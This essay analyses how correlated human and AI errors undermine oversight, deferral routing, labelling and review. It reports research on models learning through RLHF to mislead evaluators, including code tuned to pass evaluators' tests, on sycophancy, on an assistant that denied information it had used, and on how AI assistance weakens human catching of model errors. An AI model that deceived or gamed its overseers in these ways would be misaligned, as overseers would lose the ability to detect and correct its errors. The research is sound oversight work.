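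In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists made both errors: they gave the software too little weight and neglected the dependence between its reading and their own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the first were their only error, the software's output would still improve their diagnoses. But neglecting the dependence can make diagnoses worse for some combinations of the two readings, as happened here. Telling these radiologists to trust the software more would therefore address only the first error.

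Given how the radiologists used the software, the best policy would assign most patients to either a radiologist alone or the software alone, and few to a radiologist with the software. If the radiologists had correctly combined the software's output with their own reading, many more patients would have benefited from the joint reading. CheXpert is an academic system from 2019, and a newer one would probably strengthen the case for using the software alone. The result about double counting depends less on the software's age, because any system that reads the same X-ray will share evidence with the radiologist.

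### How assistance removes human corrections

Shi and colleagues ran the largest study of how assistance changes the overlap, to find out whether people can help oversee AI systems. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets in six areas. Tasks included judging whether an AI agent's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an order, and which statements about a culture were true. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. The human answer to each item was the one that got the most votes from three raters.

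Without assistance, these panels were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of items (Ω) and only Sonnet on 15.5% (R), so an oracle router would have been right on 78.0%. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview were similar.

On the test items, people's errors correlated less with the models' errors (φ = 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (φ = 0.60), so each model was better paired with people than with the other model. Gemini was more accurate than the panels overall, but the panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

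Other raters worked with one of two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. Raters saw the answers in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage them from simply accepting Sonnet's top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

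Shi and colleagues compared the panels' answers with each model's separate answers to the same items. The values of Ω and φ under assistance and the accuracies on items the model got right can be calculated from their published figures.

| | No assistance, compared with Sonnet | Sonnet's candidate answers | No assistance, compared with Gemini | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
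| Where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity (Ω) | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

With assistance, people agreed more often with the model when it was right but corrected far fewer of its errors when it was wrong. These changes largely offset each other, so overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, much less than either. People's errors also came to resemble the model's at least as closely as the errors of another company's model do.

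These comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the assistance caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. The groups may have differed in other ways, and some were small. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without assistance, compared with 43 for the subtask version. Still, human accuracy on the model's errors was more than 14 points lower with each kind of assistance, and the records of individual items suggest how this could have happened.

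In one item, an AI assistant picked out a statistic about eating disorders as matching the user's "demographic trend", which assumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, which matched the reference label. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers called it honest, one with complete confidence, even though the candidates included the right answer. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception tasks and 16% of the time on a task about which of two replies a user would prefer.

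Dividing the task into subtasks could also steer raters. For one choice between two replies, Gemini created subtasks on which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and filled in the same reply for both. All three assisted raters accepted that reply, but all three unassisted raters had chosen the other one, which matched the reference label. The method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

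Assistance can also cause errors that the model doesn't make. In one example, Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a puzzle about birth years, but raters saw only its subtasks. Three raters started from different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

Routers achieved little of the possible gain from choosing between human and model answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, model, and type of assistance. For each combination, they used the routing rule that scored best on the test items, which favors the routers. Even so, the routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human panel and the model alone. One rule used the human answer whenever Gemini's confidence fell below a threshold. It chose the unassisted panel on only 54 of 3,163 items and made 15 of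 the 418 corrections the panel could have supplied.

Assistance loses most of its benefit when combined with a router, but keeps much of its harm. Persuading people to agree with the model when it is right adds little, because the router would usually have kept the model's answer anyway, but if they are persuaded when the model is wrong, the router can no longer get a correction from them. On Sonnet's errors, accuracy after routing was 7.2 points lower when raters had Sonnet's candidates than when they were unassisted. On Gemini's errors, it was 1.7 points lower with Gemini's subtasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

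### Showing evidence without a verdict

How much people over-rely on a model depends on what they see. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues compared one unassisted group with nine groups that each saw a different form of assistance. Each group had about 72 people, and no one took part in more than one group. The main comparison used the 280 low-confidence sentences from the routing experiment. The model was right on only about 60% of these, so the experiment was a demanding test of whether people could resist bad advice.

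The table gives the results for seven of the nine forms, compared with the unassisted group.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
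| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with selected quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and accuracy when the model was wrong was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without assistance. Raters who saw only the evidence had to draw their own conclusions, and a quotation from a website can be useful even if the model misinterpreted it.

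Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the model was right, raising their accuracy to 86%, but misled them when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict alone didn't cause statistically significant over-reliance, but the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.054 or higher), so verdicts may not be harmless. Confidence scores didn't prevent over-reliance, even though the scores on these sentences were low.

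Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people shown the search results and quotations, so that they could use majority votes. The whole system was 91.3% accurate when the low-confidence sentences went to these assisted raters, compared with 89.3% when they went to unassisted ones. Unlike the assistance that Shi and colleagues tested, this form improved the combined accuracy of people and the model.

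The benefit didn't last. In a later wave with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences (p = 0.647), and showing everything, including the verdicts and confidence, now clearly reduced the odds of a right answer, by about 27%. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. As people get better at finding evidence themselves, the model helps them less, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. The waves took place at different times, so other differences between them may have contributed. A form of assistance that helps new reviewers may need retesting once they gain experience.

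### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

These mixed results fit a broader pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the human was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Most of the systems in these experiments are now several years old, and today's models more often outperform people.

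Over-reliance can't fully explain this shortfall, because someone who accepted every answer from a more accurate AI would do exactly as well as the AI. To do worse, people must also reject some of its right answers. Jain and colleagues' raters were wrong on 14% of the sentences that the model had judged correctly, even though they could see the reasoning and verdicts.

The ChatBench workers also rejected too much good advice. According to Kong and colleagues, AI help raised their accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Those working with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o would have scored alone. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. A statistical rule based on the workers' stated confidence and GPT-4o's usual accuracy on each question would have followed GPT-4o in 92% of those cases and scored 87.7%.

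The same kind of rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers who used Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues suggest that these workers could read the weaker model's reasoning and sometimes recognise that it was bad, which the rule couldn't do. People therefore have some ability to tell good advice from bad, which a policy of simply trusting the model more would waste.

There is less agreement about why people reject good advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to the software. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweighted AI advice when it was a recommendation in words instead of a probability. By contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that people checking facts online gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgement. The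 cause matters for training, because telling people how accurate a model is won't help much if they overestimate themselves.

People can reject good advice and accept bad advice within the same task, and changing their general level of trust reduces one error but increases the other. In the subtasks of Shi and colleagues' study, for example, human accuracy was higher on the items that Gemini got right, by an amount equal to 7.3% of all items, and lower on the items it got wrong, by 5.3% of all items, for a net gain of 2 points. With a more accurate model, the same changes in behaviour would produce a larger net gain because there would be fewer errors to copy. People would look more accurate but would still catch fewer of the model's remaining errors.

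Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy for their fact-checking task was to let the AI, GPT-4o, decide when it was confident and send the other statements to people. Showing people the AI's prediction for those statements added almost nothing. Showing predictions was clearly worthwhile only if a human had to make every decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide them all.

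## When the correct answers come from the same humans

An answer counts as an error only if it differs from the reference label, so every error rate and φ depends on where the labels come from. Learning to defer uses these labels alongside human answers, and often the same people supply both. A hospital's past diagnoses were mostly made by its own doctors, and a platform's list of rule-breaking posts comes from its moderators' decisions.

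Leitão lists labels that are independent of the humans as one of the requirements organisations often can't meet. In fraud detection, for example, a purchase that an analyst declines never happens, so nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. We eventually learn whether the analyst was right about approved purchases, but the only label for a declined one is the analyst's opinion.

### How shared errors disappear from the data

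In the running example, the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and the human on 200. Both are wrong on 68, so φ is 0.4. Suppose the items are yes/no questions, so a human and a model that are both wrong give the same answer. To save money, a hospital accepts every answer on which its doctor and its model agree, and sends only the disagreements to an expert panel. The panel never sees the 68 joint errors, so those wrong answers become the reference labels even if the panel makes no mistakes.

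Measured against these labels, the model is wrong on 32 items and the human on 132, and they are never wrong together. The error correlation is therefore

φ = (0 − 0.032 × 0.132) / √(0.032 × 0.968 × 0.132 × 0.868) ≈ −0.07.

An auditor would conclude that the model and the human fail on slightly different items. The human would appear to correct all of the model's errors, when the true share is 32%. An oracle router would appear to reach 100% accuracy instead of 93.2%. The measured rate of confident joint error would be zero, even if the model and the human had both been certain of all 68 wrong answers.

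The last column of the table shows what happens if the hospital simply uses the doctor's answers as the labels.

| | Correct labels | Labels that copy the joint errors | Labels that copy every human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's measured error rate | 10% | 3.2% | 16.4% |
| Human's measured error rate | 20% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the human right (Ω) | 3.2% | 3.2% | 16.4% |
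| Only the model right (R) | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| φ | 0.4 | −0.07 | undefined |

Partial copying has a smaller effect. If the labels repeat only half of the joint errors, the measured φ is about 0.25. Wrong labels can also raise φ, because an item that both parties got right then counts as a joint error.

Quality control doesn't necessarily catch these labels. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe an annotator who prefers the longer of two replies, although the shorter one is better. Two reviewers approve the label, but if they also like long replies, their approval shows only that they have the same bias. Yang and colleagues prove that a system treating such checks as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

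### What a router learns from these labels

Labels that copy only the joint errors make the system look more accurate than it is, so nobody sees a reason to consult a specialist about the 68 items. They don't mislead a router about whom to choose. The opportunity and the override risk are the same in the first two columns, because an item that both parties get wrong doesn't count toward either.

Labels that also copy the human's other errors do mislead the router. In the last column, the human appears perfect, so the router learns to defer every case. Measured accuracy rises from the model's 83.6% to 100%, while true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

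The hospital could ask other doctors for the labels, but this helps only on items that most of them get right. Suppose the labels for some group of yes/no items are right with probability ℓ, and a human or model is right with probability p. If their errors are independent within the group, the label agrees with that party's answer with probability

pℓ + (1 − p)(1 − ℓ).

The measured gap in accuracy between human and model is the true gap multiplied by 2ℓ − 1, where ℓ is the accuracy of the labels. Labels that are 90% accurate shrink the gap by a fifth, and labels that are less than 50% accurate reverse it.

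This would happen with the rare type of item on which the model is right 40% of the time and doctors 30%. Labels set by a majority vote of three such doctors are right only 21.6% of the time. Measured against those labels, a doctor appears to be right 61% of the time and the model 56%, so a router trained on them would defer these items to doctors and make more errors. A larger panel would make the labels even worse, as Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of majority voting predicts.

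### Closed loops

The problem can persist when a system keeps learning from its own decisions. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the people who receive deferred items also provide the training labels. In its example, a company that is automating part of its hiring has no suitable dataset, so employees judge the first applicants, and their judgements train both the classifier and the router.

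When no correct answers are available, the simplest method is to treat the combined verdict as the truth. After each item, training gives more weight to everyone who agreed with the verdict and less to everyone else. An employee who is right when most colleagues are wrong therefore loses influence.

Suppose 80% of the employees always judge group A correctly but guess at random about group B, and the other 20% do the reverse. A randomly chosen employee will judge applicants from group A correctly 90% of the time and those from group B 60% of the time. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on the system's own verdicts doesn't reduce this 30-point gap.

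A classifier trained on human labels gives the most frequent label to items that look alike to it. This can remove mistakes that a minority of people make, but it can also make the classifier repeat a majority's mistake on every such item. Suppose all tumours of some recognisable type are malignant, but doctors call 70% of them benign. A classifier trained on those labels would call every one benign. If the doctors made this mistake only 30% of the time, the classifier would call every one malignant.

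The system's records don't easily solve this problem either. In Leitão's example, analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because they were difficult for the model. The records contain no human answers for purchases on which the model was confident, so they can't reveal a blind spot that the model and the analysts share on those purchases.

Keswani and colleagues propose starting with some outside knowledge of who is good at what. For example, a platform might send posts in a dialect to moderators who write in it. They tested this on artificial data with two simulated experts, each perfect on one kind of item and right only 20% of the time on the other. Treating the experts' combined answers as the truth gave 60% accuracy, the same as picking an expert at random. A weak hint about which expert suited which kind of item raised accuracy to 92% in one run. On a set of about 25,000 Twitter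 posts with 40 simulated moderators, random committees of five were right 79% of the time. Identifying two suitable moderators for each of two dialects raised accuracy to 82% or 83%, depending on the method.

The remedy works only if someone is right about each kind of item and the company has some idea who that is. Real moderators may also differ from one another less than the simulated ones did. If they all share a misconception, changing their weights won't correct it.

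Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, avoid labels by training on the observed results of decisions, such as the profit on a loan. But if lenders have always refused a certain kind of applicant, the data can't show how those loans would have turned out. For such cases, they propose treating consistent decisions as a sign of expertise. This can be right, but a prejudice shared by all the lenders would make their decisions just as consistent.

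Correlated errors remain a problem without human supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that when a model judges its own answers, the answering and judging roles may adapt to the same errors, until the judge marks every answer correct.

### Training on approval

Language models learn from human judgement more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. If raters miss some kind of error, nothing in this process penalises it, and if the error makes a reply more appealing, that reply scores higher.

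Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 people with reading or teaching experience had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, and compared each model before and after RLHF.

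| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness, but the people caught only 30% to 52% of the errors afterwards, down from 53% to 70% before. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing a problem's two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. One program from the trained model passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

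Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later undermined much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the model being trained saw only about the first tenth of a typical story. Because 86% to 88% of these fragments didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the model could only learn to be persuasive. When they provided the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

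They corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' results therefore show that people approve more wrong answers from a model that learned to persuade without access to the facts, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The evidence is better for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some forms of it grow stronger after RLHF, possibly because raters favour replies that support their views. Sycophancy creates joint errors directly, since a model that repeats the user's opinion is wrong whenever the user is. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons can't fix sycophancy, because the comparisons themselves reflect raters' preference for agreement.

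### Weak supervisors and strong students

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on research tasks that people can't easily judge. One alternative it considers is to train models on tasks that people can judge and hope that the models will generalise. Burns and colleagues tested a related hope in 2023, using a weak model in place of the human. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them.

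The student can correct some of the errors in its labels for the same reason the tumour classifier can. Scattered mistakes are hard to reproduce because no simple rule predicts them, but a systematic mistake, such as always preferring the longer reply, is easy to learn.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that learn by a simple linear method. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. The student's squared error is then

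error it would make even with perfect labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error.

In one of their examples, the supervisor's squared error stays at 5, but the student's can be either 3 or 6. This can happen if the supervisor's error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A student that inherits only the smaller part has an error of 3, while one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

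Goel and colleagues measured the effect of similarity with 12 pairs of small language models on 15 tasks. The student gained more on tasks where its errors initially overlapped less with the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Part of this correlation arises because errors also tend to overlap less when the two models differ in accuracy. Controlling for that difference weakens the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

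On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, and the supervisors were 79.2% accurate. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, and training on correct labels raised it to 86.3%. When the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels copied the error 28.1% of the time and was right the other 71.9%. The published averages also imply that the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels were both wrong on about 11% of items, so even correct labels wouldn't have taught the student to avoid roughly half of the supervisor's errors.

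This experiment used models as supervisors. Human mistakes may be harder to filter out, because a language model may already have learned the common ones from its training text.

### Estimating errors without trusted labels

Comparing several people's answers won't necessarily reveal the errors they share. Li and Cai point out that adding the same amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. Disagreements between supervisors therefore show only how their errors differ.

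Statisticians have estimated observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers since *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The method starts with a guess at the true answer for each item, such as the majority verdict. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each observer is wrong, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

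The standard version assumes conditional independence, meaning that only the true answer links one observer's answers to another's. Under this assumption, Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies for yes/no questions. Each observer has an unknown false-positive rate and false-negative rate, and the share of true "yes" answers is also unknown, so R observers give 2R + 1 unknowns. The possible answer patterns give 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. Two observers give five unknowns but only three frequencies, while three observers give seven of each, so estimating the unknowns for a doctor and a model requires at least one more reader.

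The method gives misleading results if the assumption is false. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each party is equally likely to get either one wrong. Define a party's skill as s = 1 − 2e, where e is its error rate, so a perfect reader has a skill of 1 and a guesser 0. For any two parties, let g be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If errors are independent, g is the product of the two skills. With a human (H), a model (A) and a third reader (3), this gives

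s_H² = g_HA · g_H3 / g_A3,

and similar formulas for the other two.

We can add a third reader to the running example, one who is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the human and the model. The human and the model agree on 83.6% of items, the human and the third reader on 68%, and the model and the third reader on 74%. The values of g are 0.672, 0.36 and 0.48, so the human's estimated skill is √(0.672 × 0.36 / 0.48), or 0.71, which corresponds to an estimated error rate of 14.5%.

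| | True error rate | Estimate that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | 14.5% |
| Model | 10% | 2.7% |
| Third reader | 20% | 24.6% |

The method treats the shared errors as evidence of skill and attributes the disagreements to errors by the independent reader. No test of fit would reveal the mistake, because three independent parties with the estimated error rates would produce each pattern of answers exactly as often as the real parties do.

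Walter and Irwig's data may contain this problem. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. According to the estimates, readers 1 and 3 had very similar error rates and reader 2 made more errors. But Walter and Irwig note that the results would also be consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3.

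Medical statisticians now have many models that allow for dependence between tests, but Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that researchers often can't tell whether two tests are dependent. In simulations, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* found that ignoring dependence exaggerates how much a second test adds to the first, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a second check.

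If the errors may depend on each other in any way, the answers contain no information about the truth. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for panels of language models that label items "yes" or "no". A panel might produce the same mix of answers whether the truth is "yes" or "no", in which case the observed answers fit any share of true "yes" items from 0% to 100%. More models or more data can't rule this out, because such a panel could produce any results.

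### What makes the errors measurable again

To rule out such explanations, researchers need information from outside the answers, such as a source with a known error rate that they know is independent of both the human and the model. In the example, if they know that the third reader is independent and has a skill of 0.6, they can calculate a skill of 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 for the human and 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 for the model, which are the true values. If their errors were independent, the human and the model would agree on 74% of items. They actually agree on 83.6%, which implies a φ of 0.4.

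If the third reader's error rate is unknown, a fourth reader who is independent of the other three can make up for it. The human and the two extra readers form one independent trio, and the model and the same two readers form another, so the method works on each trio separately. But someone still has to establish that the extra readers are independent, which can't be done from their answers alone.

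A shared-factor model instead represents the cause of the dependence. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the scores language models give as judges reflect both true quality and other influences, such as a preference for long answers. One version of the method can separate these influences mathematically if the judges fall into three groups that are independent once the influences are known. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

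The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually assume it is the one causing the strongest shared variation, and suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify it when that assumption may not hold. The assumption could be wrong if a shared blind spot causes the strongest variation, and the human ratings could fail to correct it if the raters have the same blind spot.

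Chen and colleagues give a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose a test against trusted labels shows that a panel flags at least 90% of toxic posts and passes at least 90% of harmless ones. If it flags 30% of new posts, the true share of toxic posts lies between (0.3 + 0.9 − 1)/0.9 and 0.3/0.9, or 22% and 33%, however the panel's errors depend on each other. The range is valid only if the tested error rates hold for the new posts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that in general they may not, because a judge's error rates can depend on what it is judging.

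A few trusted labels can also help a lot. Li and Cai show that the number of clean labels needed to choose among weak supervisors depends mainly on the unresolved differences between supervisors rather than on the student's complexity. A hospital could therefore have independent specialists label a small random sample, including items on which its doctors and model agree.

### When human opinion is the standard

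All of this assumes that a correct answer exists. For value judgements, such as whether a joke is offensive or which of two replies is kinder, human opinion may seem to be the only standard for judging the labels. If almost everyone finds a joke offensive, it is hard to say what it would mean for them all to be mistaken.

But many value judgements depend on facts. A moderator who doesn't know a dialect may mistake a friendly remark for an insult. The moderator and the model can then share a factual error about what the post means, even if there is no fact about how much offence is too much.

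People can also be wrong by their own standards. Someone may approve a long argument after reading it for three minutes but reject it after an hour. Wen and colleagues define the reward they really want as the verdict of experts without a time limit, which is still human judgement. The same definition works for questions of value if people's views settle once they have had enough time and information. A judgement is then wrong if it differs from that settled view, and a model trained on hurried reviews can easily make the same errors as the reviewers.

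It also matters whose opinion the system should follow. If a forum wants to apply its members' standards, a panel of outside moderators can get those standards wrong, even if they agree with each other and with the model. The members' own views provide a label independent of the panel. Similarly, Walter and Irwig note that in diagnosis, an observer who often disagrees with the majority may be using different criteria rather than making more mistakes.

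These replies don't cover every case. Well-informed people may still disagree after taking their time, and a forum may have no agreed standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major papers on RLHF don't report how often their raters agreed, so readers can't tell whether the raters had a common view for the model to learn. Without a common view, φ can measure only how often the human and the model depart from one chosen set of opinions. Whether to defer then depends on who should have the authority to decide, and accuracy figures can't settle that question.

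## What agreement proves when the correlation is unknown

A hospital that can't check every answer could accept the ones on which its doctor and its model agree without checking them. How often those answers are wrong depends on how correlated the doctor's and the model's errors are, which the hospital usually doesn't know.

The table shows how often they are wrong in the running example, where the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no items and the human on 200.

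| φ | Items they agree on | Agreed but wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Items they disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 836 | 68 | 8.1% | 16.4% |
| 2/3 | 900 | 100 | 11.1% | 10% |

The model's answers are wrong 10% of the time overall. When the human agrees with an answer, the chance that it is wrong falls to 2.7% if the model's and human's errors are independent, but only to 8.1% if the errors have a correlation of φ = 0.4. At φ = 2/3, an agreed answer is wrong slightly more often than the model's average answer, because the human then disagrees with the model only when the model is right.

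Agreement is evidence for an answer only if the human agrees with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Before the human answers, the odds that the model is right are 9 to 1. If the human's errors are independent of the model's, the human agrees with 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds by 4, to 36 to 1. If the errors correlate at φ = 0.4, the human agrees with 85% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, and agreement raises the odds only to about 11 to 1. At φ = 0.56, the human agrees with 87.5% of each, so agreement doesn't change the odds.

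Disagreements are the only warning of errors the hospital can see without knowing the correct answers. A higher correlation makes disagreements rarer, which can look like better accuracy. A better doctor and a better model, wrong on 10% and 8% of items with independent errors, would also disagree on 16.4% of items, but less than 1% of their agreed answers would be wrong.

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when there are many ways to be wrong. If the items had four options, and both parties chose the same wrong option in only a third of their joint errors, 2.9% of agreed answers would be wrong at φ = 0.4. Extra options don't make agreement more reliable when the parties share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong option.

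### Talking until they agree

The human and the model could also discuss each item, which might seem to make their final agreement more trustworthy. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) study this for two honest, perfectly rational reasoners in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Robert Aumann had observed that such reasoners can reach agreement just by taking turns stating their current estimates. Scott Aaronson later showed that how much they need to communicate depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know.

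A doctor and a model can agree on a poor estimate. Suppose a patient needs treatment only if exactly one of two tests is positive, and the tests are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The doctor has seen one result and the model has seen the other. Both put the chance that the patient needs treatment at 50%, so they agree from the start, although the two results together would show whether the patient needs it.

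Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy if the two parties' information is substitutable, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. The two test results don't meet this condition because each is useless without the other.

However, "accurate" here means close to what the parties would conclude if they pooled everything they know. A doctor and a model that have seen only the same misleading shadow on an X-ray meet the condition, since neither can tell the other anything new. They will agree on exactly the estimate the shadow supports, but it may still be wrong. The theorem gives no protection against evidence that misleads them both.

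### A right label or a shared bias

Organisations that need more certainty often ask for another review. Yang and colleagues built JABER to decide when another review of labelled data is worthwhile. It starts with a yes/no label someone has already assigned, and can accept the label, ask for a review, ask for a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. Each step has a cost, and a wrong final label carries a penalty.

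JABER tracks two hidden variables for each item: whether the label is right, and whether a shared bias, such as the preference for longer replies, is active. An active bias affects every reviewer of that item. The chance that a reviewer approves the label is

σ(w + u·d) if the label is right, and σ(−w + u·d) if it is wrong,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts log odds into a probability, w is the reviewer's skill, u is 1 if the bias is active and 0 otherwise, and d is how strongly the bias favours the label. For example, if w is 1.39 and d is twice that, the chances of approval are:

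| | No bias | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 80% | 98.5% |
| Label wrong | 20% | 80% |

If the label is wrong and the bias is active, about eight in ten reviewers will approve it. A system that ignores the bias will multiply the odds that the label is right by 4 for each approval and divide them by 4 for each rejection. After eight approvals and two rejections, the odds are 4,096 times higher. If the system started with a 70% probability that the label is right, it now has 99.99%, and further reviews will raise that probability. The same happens whenever the bias is strong enough for reviewers to approve a wrong label more than half the time.

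JABER keeps a separate probability for each of the four cells in the table. An approval rate of 80% rules out the cells at 98.5% and 20%, but fits the other two equally well. Suppose JABER began with a 70% chance that the label was right and, independently, a 20% chance that the bias was active. The initial chance of a right label with no bias was 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and of a wrong label with the bias, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Reviews never change the ratio between these two, so JABER's confidence in the label levels off at 56/62, or about 90%, however many reviewers approve it.

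The two cells match exactly at only one strength of bias, but a close match also makes reviews nearly useless. Yang and colleagues found a close match in LLMBar, a set of language-model judgements that people have also labelled. On its hardest items, follow-up judgements supported 68.8% of the right initial choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones. More of these judgements cost more than they saved.

The model needs to track the joint probability of the label being right and the bias being active, because the two separate probabilities don't determine whether another review will help. Suppose each is 50%. If the likely explanations are "right without bias" and "wrong with bias", another review won't help. If they are "right with bias" and "wrong without bias", the approval rates are 98.5% and 20%, so another review can easily tell them apart.

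### When a fresh label or an arbitrator helps

A fresh label comes from someone who answers the question without being asked to judge the existing label. It helps separate the two explanations only if the bias is stronger or weaker, relative to skill, than it is in a review. Suppose the bias is half as strong in fresh labelling. A new labeller would match the existing label 80% of the time if that label is right and there is no bias, and 50% of the time if it is wrong and the bias is present. A match would then raise confidence from the 90% ceiling to 94%, and a mismatch would lower it to 79%. If the bias is just as strong in fresh labelling, the new label gives JABER no evidence about which explanation is true.

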